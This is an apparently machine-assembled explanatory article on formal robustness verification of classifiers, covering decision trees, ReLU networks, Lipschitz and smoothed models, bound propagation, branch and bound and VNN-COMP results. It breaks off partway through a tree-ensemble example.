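# Why no single robustness verifier covers decision trees, Lipschitz networks, smoothed classifiers and ReLU networks

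## Four kinds of classifier and what it means to verify one

Robustness verification means proving that a classifier gives the same output for every small change to an input. A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Trained classifiers often fail under changes that a person would not notice. An input altered so that the classifier assigns it a different class is called an adversarial input. A proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, while testing covers only known ones. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, points out that many defences that improved robustness in tests later fell to more sophisticated attacks.

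A robustness verifier is a program that produces such proofs. Verifiers exist for decision trees, ReLU networks, Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers, but they are different programs based on different mathematics, and none covers all four.

### What a verifier proves

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write the property on one line. A model f is locally robust at an input x, for a bound ε, if

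f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x′ within distance ε of x form the perturbation set, whose shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, so its perturbation set is a box. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance and gives a ball. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, which gives a diamond in two dimensions.

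Local robustness is separate from accuracy. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust, however many it mislabels. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) therefore distinguishes two kinds of failure, mislabeling an input x and giving some nearby input a different label from x. Anyone who knows the correct label can check for the first by running the classifier once on x. A verifier checks for the second, which is harder.

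Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction holds wherever the margin is positive, so verification means minimising the margin over the perturbation set. If the minimum is above zero, the classifier is robust on that set. Finding the exact minimum may take too much computation, and Li and colleagues note that a lower bound can be used instead. A lower bound above zero still proves robustness, but one below zero is inconclusive because the true minimum may lie on either side of zero.

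One can also ask how far the robustness extends. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the minimal adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of that change, and a verifier gives a lower bound. The lower bound is the certified radius, a distance within which the classifier is proven robust. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.3 and a verifier certifies 0.1, the true robust distance is between 0.1 and 0.3.

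A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input as robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "not verified" for a robust input. Some verifiers draw random samples and issue probabilistic certificates, which may be wrong with a small, stated probability, often 0.1 per cent. At that level, unlucky sampling will cause the verifier to certify a given non-robust input in at most one run in a thousand. The figure does not measure how much of the perturbation set is safe.

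Soundness and completeness are defined for exact arithmetic, but computers round. This has caused trouble in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural-network verifiers that awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the rules might count both as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output in one fixed software environment. If the output meets the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise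 a tool that claimed a proof. They call the rule a compromise and concede that, for cases very near a boundary, every verdict depends on the software that runs the network.

### The four families

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one coordinate of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with sides set by the thresholds along the path. The tree's output is therefore constant on each of finitely many boxes and jumps at their edges. In practice, people mostly use tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, sometimes hundreds, or take a vote among them.

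A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the "rectified linear unit", max(0, z). Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Each unit therefore either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so the full network is a continuous function made of linear pieces.

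The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the quick way to bound it, multiplying together a bound for each layer, usually gives a number far too large to prove robustness. A Lipschitz network is built or trained so that a small bound is known. One design uses orthogonal layers, which preserve l2 distances and so have a constant of exactly 1. A network can be both a Lipschitz network and a ReLU network.

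A smoothed classifier is built from another model, the base classifier, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. The base classifier can be any classifier, including a decision tree. The exact class probabilities involve an integral that nobody can compute for a realistic model, so the software estimates them by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and counting how often it predicts each class.

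### Why test queries are not enough

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on x and on a million other points of the perturbation set, and gets class A every time. The classifier may return A on the whole set, in which case it is robust at x. It may also return A everywhere except at one point p that the tester did not try, where it returns B, in which case it is not robust. No procedure that uses only the queried outputs can tell these cases apart, because the outputs are the same in both. This holds even if the tester chooses each query based on the previous results.

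Ashtiani and colleagues make this precise for functions on the plane that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. No certifier with a finite query budget works for this class, even if it is excused from deciding cases where that point falls in a thin shell just outside the ball. They prove this by placing the point where the certifier made no query, either inside the ball or beyond the shell, depending on which makes the certifier's verdict wrong.

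An isolated point may look like a trick, since no neural network behaves that way. Ordinary models allow the same construction, however. Take the score 1 − ReLU(x) on a single number x, where a positive score means class A, and query it at every hundredth from −0.99 to 0.99. All the scores are positive. Now subtract

250 × [ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.509)].

This is a spike of height 1 that is zero outside the interval from 0.501 to 0.509. The new function is still a small ReLU network, with three additional units, and it matches the old one at every queried point. At 0.505 its score is −0.505, so it predicts class B. If the grid of queries is finer, a narrower spike has the same effect. A decision tree needs only two more thresholds, at 0.501 and 0.509, with a leaf for class B between them.

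Minimising the margin is a global optimisation problem, and that field has a similar general result. Baritompa and Stephens (1996), in *Global optimization requires global information*, showed that a deterministic algorithm without global information about a function must sample arbitrarily close to every point of the domain to find the optimum value. Random sampling does not remove the limit, since for some functions its chance of success is as small as one likes. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that an attacker comes to know the function exactly only as the number of queries goes to infinity. Unlike an attacker, who can stop at the first success, a verifier has to rule out every point.

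SobolBox, Sarthak Das's entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, works from queries alone. It samples the network at evenly spread points and refines the most promising regions with standard optimisers. If it finds no violation and the output range it has found excludes one, it reports that the property holds. That range can be too narrow but not too wide, so the tool's own description in the report by Ladner and colleagues calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The method is a legitimate way to search for counterexamples, because a counterexample can be checked by running the network once.

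Queries do suffice when enough is known about the function beforehand. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of a classifier that divides the plane along a straight line. If the perturbation set is an l1 ball, which is a diamond centred on x, querying x and the four corners is enough, because if all five points lie on one side of the line, so does the rest of the diamond. For the same classifiers and an l2 ball, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc between two queried points. If the certifier may treat a disc of radius 1 and one of radius 1 + γ as interchangeable, it can query the corners of a polygon that fits between the two circles, and the number of corners needed grows as 1/√γ.

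A limit on the rate of change is another such piece of knowledge. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies algorithms that query a function with a known Lipschitz constant and return their best point with a guaranteed bound on how far its value falls below the true maximum. Knowing that the score changes by at most 1 per unit would rule out the spike above without a search, because the spike's steep side has slope 251.

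A sound verifier therefore needs information beyond the queried outputs. For trees and ReLU networks, it reads the thresholds or weights, a finite list that determines the function at every point. For Lipschitz networks, it uses the known limit on the rate of change. Where neither is usable, smoothing replaces the model with one that has such a limit, because averaging over noise prevents the class probabilities from changing quickly, however erratic the base classifier is. This limit also lets smoothing use random sampling despite Baritompa and Stephens's result, since the samples only estimate one probability at x and do not search the perturbation set.

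### One boundary, four calculations

We can apply all four methods to the same example. The input is a single number x, the test point is x = 0, and the class boundary is at x = 1.

As a tree, the classifier is "A if x ≤ 1, otherwise B". It has two leaves, whose boxes are the numbers up to 1 and the numbers above 1. For each leaf whose class differs from the test point's, Chen and colleagues compute the smallest change that moves the point into that leaf's box, then take the minimum. Here only one leaf has a different class, and its edge is 1 away from the point, so the radius is 1. For a single tree under the l∞ norm, this takes time proportional to the number of nodes. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives a time bound proportional to the number of nodes times the number of input coordinates for any of the usual norms.

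A ReLU network can define the margin of A over B as 1 − ReLU(x). For x ≤ 0, the unit outputs zero and the margin is 1. For x ≥ 0, the margin is 1 − x, which stays positive until x reaches 1, so the radius is again 1. If ties go to A, this network and the tree assign the same class to every number.

The Lipschitz calculation uses the same margin but does not use its shape. The margin is 1 at 0 and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before distance 1. If the best available bound on the Lipschitz constant were 2, the certified radius would be 0.5, but the true robust distance would not change.

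The last method smooths the tree with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5. The base tree returns A whenever the noise is at most 1, which is two standard deviations, so the probability of A is p = Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For Gaussian noise the certified l2 radius is σ times Φ⁻¹(p), here 0.5 × 2 = 1. In practice, a verifier has to estimate p from samples and use a conservative lower bound. If the samples showed only that p is at least 0.95, the certified radius would shrink to 0.82.

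The four radii agree because the example is simple. They no longer agree if we add the dip between 0.501 and 0.509, as a spike in the network and an extra leaf in the tree.

| Method | Information used | Radius with one boundary at 1 | Radius with the dip added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Thresholds | 1 | 0.501 |
| ReLU network | Weights, case by case | 1 | 0.503 |
| Lipschitz bound | Margin at 0 and Lipschitz constant | 1 | 0.004 |
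| Smoothed tree | Probability of A under noise | 1 | 0.97 |

The first two methods detect the dip and certify only up to its edge. The network's score turns negative slightly later than the tree's because its spike has sloping sides. The Lipschitz certificate is still true but almost useless, because the constant has risen from 1 to 251 and the method applies it everywhere, including the long flat stretches. The smoothed result hardly changes, since noise lands in the dip only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Its radius of 0.97 is correct for the smoothed classifier but would be false for the underlying tree, which has an adversarial input at 0.505, so anyone who certified the smoothed classifier and then deployed the tree alone would have no guarantee.

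### How the survey sorts the methods

Li and colleagues' classification of the literature shows that verification methods for neural networks depend on the kind of model. They first separate complete from incomplete methods, then deterministic from probabilistic ones, and then sort by the model each method requires. All the complete methods are for ReLU networks. The incomplete deterministic ones include methods for general networks, which mostly enclose the network's behaviour in a simpler set, and methods for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. A smaller group bounds the curvature of the network and excludes ReLU networks, because a function made of linear pieces has no curvature to bound. Every probabilistic method is for smoothed classifiers, and nobody had produced one that was also complete.

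Training adds to the division. The survey reports that a network trained to do well under one verification method often gets poor results from another. For example, a network trained for smoothing predicts well on noisy inputs, but it may have many ReLU units that can be either active or inactive within the perturbation set, which makes ReLU verification slow or loose. A low certified radius may therefore reflect a mismatch between model and method more than a weakness in the model.

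This classification covers only neural networks, so it excludes decision trees. The survey mentions them among its extensions, as models with their own verifiers.

### Three meanings of "unified verifier"

A "single verifier" can mean a single interface, where the user states a property once, in one language, and the software passes it to whichever verifier suits the model. CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, connects one specification language to nine verifiers in this way, but those separate verifiers still produce the proofs. It accepts neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier), and handles boosted trees through a separate pipeline.

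A second meaning is one encoding, which translates different models into the same mathematical language so that one general-purpose solver can decide questions about any of them. For example, z = ReLU(y) is equivalent to "either y < 0 and z = 0, or y ≥ 0 and z = y". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold together, accepts that statement directly. It also accepts the comparisons in a tree. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that verified tree ensembles with such solvers and with mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers.

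In the most demanding sense, a single verifier is one algorithm that takes any of the four kinds of model and returns a useful certificate for that same model. Shared interfaces and encodings exist in part, but Li and colleagues, whose comparison of results runs to August 2022, found no verification method that supported all the kinds of model they discuss, including trees. They explain that each method has to exploit a specific property, such as piecewise linearity, a Lipschitz bound or smoothness, to certify anything.

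## How ReLU networks are verified by splitting them into linear cases

ReLU verifiers rely on the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. A unit is "on" if it passes on the sum it receives and "off" if it outputs zero. Each combination of states gives one linear formula for the network's output, valid on the part of the input space where the units have those states. Linear programming, which minimises a linear formula under linear constraints, quickly finds the exact minimum on each part. In principle, a verifier can go through every combination and take the lowest minimum.

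The following network is small enough to do this by hand. It has two inputs, and its margin is

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The test point is the origin, where the margin is 2.5. The perturbation set is the box in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. The two sums inside the ReLUs are y1 and y2, and the units' outputs are z1 and z2.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for f | Minimum on this part of the box |
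|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| on | off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| on | on | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5, wherever x1 = 1 |

The lowest value is 0.5, so the classifier is robust on the box. This method becomes difficult for larger networks because n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each needing its own row. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, give aircraft turn advice to prevent collisions. Each has only 300 ReLU units, but that allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

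### The exact encoding of one unit

A verifier can leave the search through the combinations to a general-purpose solver by writing the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Suppose we know that y lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l is at least zero the unit is always on, and if u is at most zero it is always off, so neither kind needs a choice. Any other unit is unstable, and it gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

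z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z = y, and the first then requires y to be at least zero. With a = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and the second requires y to be at most zero. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (y, z) that the ReLU can produce.

In the example both sums lie between −2 and 2, so the first unit has z1 ≤ 2a1 and z1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1), and likewise for the second. A solver that minimises 2.5 − z1 − z2 under these constraints returns 0.5. The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but loose bounds slow the solver because it starts by allowing fractional values of a.

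### The triangle relaxation and bound propagation

That pretence is useful in itself. If a may be any number from 0 to 1, the third and fourth constraints leave most room for z when a = (y − l)/(u − l), and together they reduce to

z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, this inequality encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Replacing each unstable unit with its triangle gives a linear program with no whole-number variables. The program's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

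A cruder method, interval bound propagation, carries only a range for each unit. In the example z1 and z2 each lie between 0 and 2, so f is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This is too pessimistic, because z1 and z2 can both equal 2 only if x1 = 2, which is outside the box. The triangle gives z1 ≤ y1/2 + 1 and z2 ≤ y2/2 + 1, and substituting both yields

f ≥ 2.5 − (y1/2 + 1) − (y2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1.

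The minimum of 0.5 − x1 on the box is −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5 because the formula expresses both units in terms of the same inputs, so x2 cancels out, but it is still inconclusive. The relaxed minimum occurs at (1, 0), where the triangles allow each unit to output 1.5 although each actually outputs 1.

The substitution above is a small case of CROWN, an algorithm for bound propagation. CROWN starts from the formula for the margin in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs and works backwards. If an output z has a negative coefficient, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on z, so CROWN substitutes the top edge of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, it substitutes a line that lies below the ReLU. The result is linear in the sums y, which are linear in the outputs of the layer before, and the algorithm repeats the step until only the inputs remain. For a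 box with centre c and half-width ε, the minimum of b + Σ aᵢxᵢ is b + Σ aᵢcᵢ − ε Σ|aᵢ|, which takes no solver to compute. The bounds l and u for each hidden layer come from the same procedure, with that layer's sums in the place of the margin. (Perturbation sets in the l2 norm cause extra looseness, which a variant called SDP-CROWN addresses.)

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) writes the lower line as αy, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(y) − 0.5y for y between −1 and 1 is 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5, but a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0. A version of CROWN called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method similar to the one used to train networks. Every slope it tries is valid, so the verifier can stop the search at any time and keep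 a sound bound. All these steps are matrix operations that run quickly on graphics processors, which explains much of CROWN's advantage over a linear-programming solver.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split one unstable unit into its two states and bound each case separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, suppose we split the first unit.

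If the first unit is off, z1 is zero, and only the second unit still needs its triangle. The bound becomes f ≥ 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier can finish this case without splitting the second unit into on and off.

If the first unit is on, z1 equals x1 + x2, and the bound is 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1), so this case needs another split. With the second unit on, f = 2.5 − 2x1, and with it off, f = 2.5 − x1 − x2. Both are at least 0.5 on the box, which completes the proof with three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but on a network with hundreds of unstable units, proving a case early lets the verifier skip every combination below it.

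Splitting also supplies a constraint on the inputs, which plain bound propagation ignores. For example, suppose a network with inputs from −1 to 1 reduces to 0.5 + x in the case x ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation gives a lower bound of −0.5, the minimum over the whole input range, although the minimum for x ≥ 0 is 0.5. Subtracting βx, for some β ≥ 0, can only lower the formula where x ≥ 0, so the new formula's minimum over the whole range is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5. The β-CROWN algorithm does this for every split and tunes the multipliers β along with the slopes α. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters.

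The order of the splits matters a great deal, so verifiers use heuristics to estimate which unit to split next to improve the bound most. Some verifiers split the input box instead of the units. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and ReLU units for larger ones. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, because the number of smaller boxes needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

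A recent addition to α,β-CROWN removes the parts of a region that a linear bound has already settled. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this domain clipping in *Clip-and-Verify*. In the worked network, the bound 0.5 − x1 is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain in doubt. On that smaller box, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, the triangles are narrower, and the same substitution gives f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x1, which is at least 0.1 and so proves robustness without a split. According to the α,β-CROWN team, clipping can cut the problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying certain stability certificates for controllers.

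### How many cases there can be

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given box is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017, and Shmuel and Katz state it for piecewise-linear activation functions generally. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and a quick method for one such problem would give quick methods for all of them. Here the proposed solution can be the on/off state of each unit, because a single linear program can then check whether a counterexample with those states exists.

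The harder half of the proof is to show that a fast verifier would solve some problem already known to be NP-complete. One such problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true. In the corresponding network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The number of true parts in the clause above is then s = A + (1 − B) + C, and ReLU(1 − s) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these terms over all clauses is the number of failed clauses.

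Fractional inputs would break this construction, because setting every variable to one half gives each clause s = 1.5, so every clause appears to hold. We therefore add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The margin is the sum of the clause terms and these variable terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero somewhere in the box exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If a margin of zero counts as a failure, proving robustness at the midpoint of the box, with l∞ radius 0.5, means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

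With c clauses and v variables, the network needs c + 2v hidden units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SAT ReLU, a test set whose networks are also this size. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the right answer is known in advance and a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the verifier.

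NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every complete verifier will take more than polynomial time on some networks, though it does not force a verifier to visit all 2ⁿ combinations. Li and colleagues report that, under the same assumption, the radius is also hard to approximate, because no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify any constant fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify.

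How hard a network is to verify depends largely on its unstable units. A tool called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that units that were always on or always off become unstable. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify. Two networks with the same behaviour, and hence the same true robustness, can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

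Worst cases also need not be typical. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers routinely handle large instances of NP-hard problems, and that better algorithms and hardware have made MILP solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. ACAS Xu gives some idea of how much faster network verification has become. Its instances originally took from seconds to days to verify, and some never finished, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

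### Bounds that involve several neurons

Better slopes and faster solvers cannot remove all the error in the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU, so no method that relaxes each unit separately can raise the bound above −0.5 on the example's box. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, after a 2019 paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues. Li and colleagues report that, in practice, the widely used linear relaxations are significantly looser than complete verification.

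A constraint on both units at once gets past it. On the box of the example,

z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + (y1 + y2)/2.

The inequality holds because its right-hand side equals 1 + x1, which is linear, and its left-hand side is convex in the inputs. The left-hand side minus the right is therefore greatest at a corner of the box, and the two sides are equal at all four corners. Adding the two triangle constraints gives the same inequality with 2 in place of 1. The joint constraint yields f ≥ 1.5 − x1, whose minimum is 0.5, the exact answer, with no splitting. The triangle constraints miss this answer because they bound each unit as if it could reach its highest value independently of the other.

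A large network has too many groups of units to try them all, so Shmuel and Katz compute joint bounds for only a small selection. They choose these units with the heuristics that branch and bound uses to pick the next split, reasoning that these already identify the units where the triangle relaxation loosens the bounds most. They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. Marabou then solved 49 per cent more queries, and running time fell by 17 per cent. The comparison was with Marabou's own base version, so it does not show how the method would perform against α,β-CROWN, which has its own way of tightening bounds.

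α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, a technique from integer programming. A cutting plane is an inequality that every genuine solution satisfies but that excludes some of the false solutions introduced by a relaxation. The joint constraint above is one. Two components of the tool, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, bring such inequalities into bound propagation, so that the verifier can use them on a graphics processor during branch and bound.

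Semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices, can also represent how units depend on one another. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, finds that the standard version still leaves significant gaps and adds the requirement that the matrix have no negative entries. The resulting problem is too large for the usual solvers at practical scale, so Rosen factorises the matrix to shrink it. A solver may then stop short of the global minimum, and the value it returns would not be a valid lower bound. The method therefore also searches for a certificate of global optimality. In the experiments, its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard version and often exact.

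The table below compares the main methods on the worked network. The radii come from repeating each calculation on a box of half-width ε, which gives an interval bound of 2.5 − 4ε, a triangle bound of 2.5 − 3ε and an exact minimum of 2.5 − 2ε. Each method certifies any radius below the one shown for it. Li and colleagues give the computational complexities listed, for a network with d layers of w units.

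| Method | Lower bound for ε = 1 | Radius | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 0.625 | Proportional to dw² |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 0.83 | Proportional to dw³ |
| Linear program with triangles | −0.5 | 0.83 | Polynomial |
| Joint constraint on both units | 0.5 | 1.25 | From dw³ to exponential, depending on the number of constraints |
| MILP or branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 | Exponential in dw at worst |

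CROWN and the linear program give the same bound here because both units have negative coefficients. In general, the linear program is at least as tight as CROWN if both start from the same bounds on the hidden units, because it can use both lower edges of each triangle, while CROWN replaces them with a single line.

### What the tools solved at VNN-COMP

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools in the July 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as the winner of every edition from 2021 to 2025, so this was its sixth win in a row. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a new tool that combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

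Entrants receive networks in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version could not express some properties that users wanted. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, such as "the input lies in this box and some other class scores higher", and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost, usually for at most six hours per benchmark. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

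The 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and nine extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues give these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 1,600:

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025 | Instances credited in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| vibecheck | 2 | – | – | – |
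| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| nnenum | 11 | 6 | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 7 | 593.3 | 1,439 |

The last row needs caution because SobolBox samples the network without reading its weights, and many of its credited results were unrefuted claims that a property held. The organisers also scored the contest a second way, accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a millionth. Under that rule, SobolBox lost credit for 382 results, and its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

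Under the second rule, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600, so no tool beat it on any of the 16 regular benchmarks. These ranged from SAT ReLU networks with as few as 100 parameters to image generators with up to 68 million. Each benchmark's score of 100 is relative to the other tools, however, so there may be instances that no tool solved.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. The image generators have only five inputs, which leaves a small region to search. The two image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs. The α,β-CROWN team made this benchmark harder by removing the images that plain CROWN could verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the extended track. Some of its instances let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528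 input values vary, so a solved instance may cover a very small perturbation set.

By 2026, seven of the nine extended benchmarks, including VGG-16, had moved to the regular track, which grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues also describe SuperSimple, a baseline entrant that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It finished ninth, ahead of four tools that were more elaborate. One of those, Agate, was an early prototype, and a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid, so the ranking reflects engineering as well as method.

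Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best-performing tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs. NeuralSAT has a similar design but draws on SAT solvers. Like them, it records why a combination of states failed, so that it can rule out the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

### Operations beyond ReLU

Most current tools accept more than ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN handles convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers (the design behind language models), max pooling, and smooth functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and sine. PyRAT's list of supported functions also includes softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and the floor function, which rounds down. By contrast, Bright, a University of Kent verifier still in development, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

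It is easier for a verifier to support an operation than to verify a large network that uses it. Bound propagation needs only a line above and a line below each function, and such lines exist for any continuous function on a bounded interval. Yet the α,β-CROWN team limited the networks in ViT, its benchmark for testing verifiers on image-classifying transformers, to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with batch normalisation.

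A split ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so after finitely many splits the verifier has nothing left to approximate. Splitting is less effective for a sigmoid because each piece is still curved. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds, and enough of them will prove any property that holds by some margin, but the bounds need not become exact after any finite number of splits. Kaulen and colleagues accordingly describe PyRAT as complete only for ReLU-based networks.

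Discontinuous functions pose a different problem. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with sign functions, which act as thresholds inside the network. Another benchmark, NN4Sys, started from a database index in which one network's prediction selects which of several others runs next. NN4Sys describes this selection step as inconvenient or unsupported for verification, so it uses a single larger network trained to replace them all.

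## How tree ensembles are verified by comparing boxes

A decision tree's output is constant on each leaf's box, so a verifier has to find which boxes the perturbation set touches and what the output is on each, rather than bound slopes. For a single tree, one pass through the nodes is enough. Most trees in use belong to ensembles, where the answer depends on which boxes of different trees overlap.

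### A single tree

Chen and colleagues describe a box as a list of intervals, one for each coordinate. The root's box is the whole input space. A node that tests x1 ≤ 3 splits only the interval for x1. Its left child keeps the part up to 3, and its right child keeps the part above 3.

The distance from an input to a box can also be computed one coordinate at a time. A coordinate inside its interval stays the same, and one outside moves to the nearer end of the interval. The distance is the norm of these changes.

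For example, a tree might first test whether x1 ≤ 3. It then tests whether x2 ≤ 6.5 if that holds, or whether x2 ≤ 5 if it fails. In both cases it returns A if the second test holds and B if it fails. The input is (1, 4), which belongs to class A.

| Leaf | Class | Change needed | l∞ distance | l2 distance | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 6.5 | A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 6.5 | B | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
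| x1 > 3, x2 ≤ 5 | A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 > 3, x2 > 5 | B | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |

The radius is the smallest distance to a leaf of class B, which is 2 for the l∞ norm, 2.24 for l2 and 2.5 for l1. The nearest B leaf is different under l1 because reaching the bottom leaf requires changing both coordinates, and l1 adds the two changes together. The method is exact, so each radius equals the true robust distance.

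Chen and colleagues keep a single box while their algorithm walks through the tree, because storing a separate box for every leaf would multiply the running time by the number of coordinates. Each step down changes one interval, so the algorithm updates the l∞ distance with one comparison, and it restores the old interval on the way back up. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* extends the shortcut to the other norms. For example, for l2 the program keeps the sum of squared changes. When a coordinate changes, it subtracts that coordinate's old square and adds the new one.

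### Why a sum of trees is harder

Suppose an ensemble adds the outputs of two trees and predicts class A if the sum is positive. T1 returns 2 if x1 ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. T2 returns −1 if x1 ≤ −0.5 and 2 otherwise. The test point is x1 = 0, where the sum is 4, and the perturbation set is |x1| ≤ 1.

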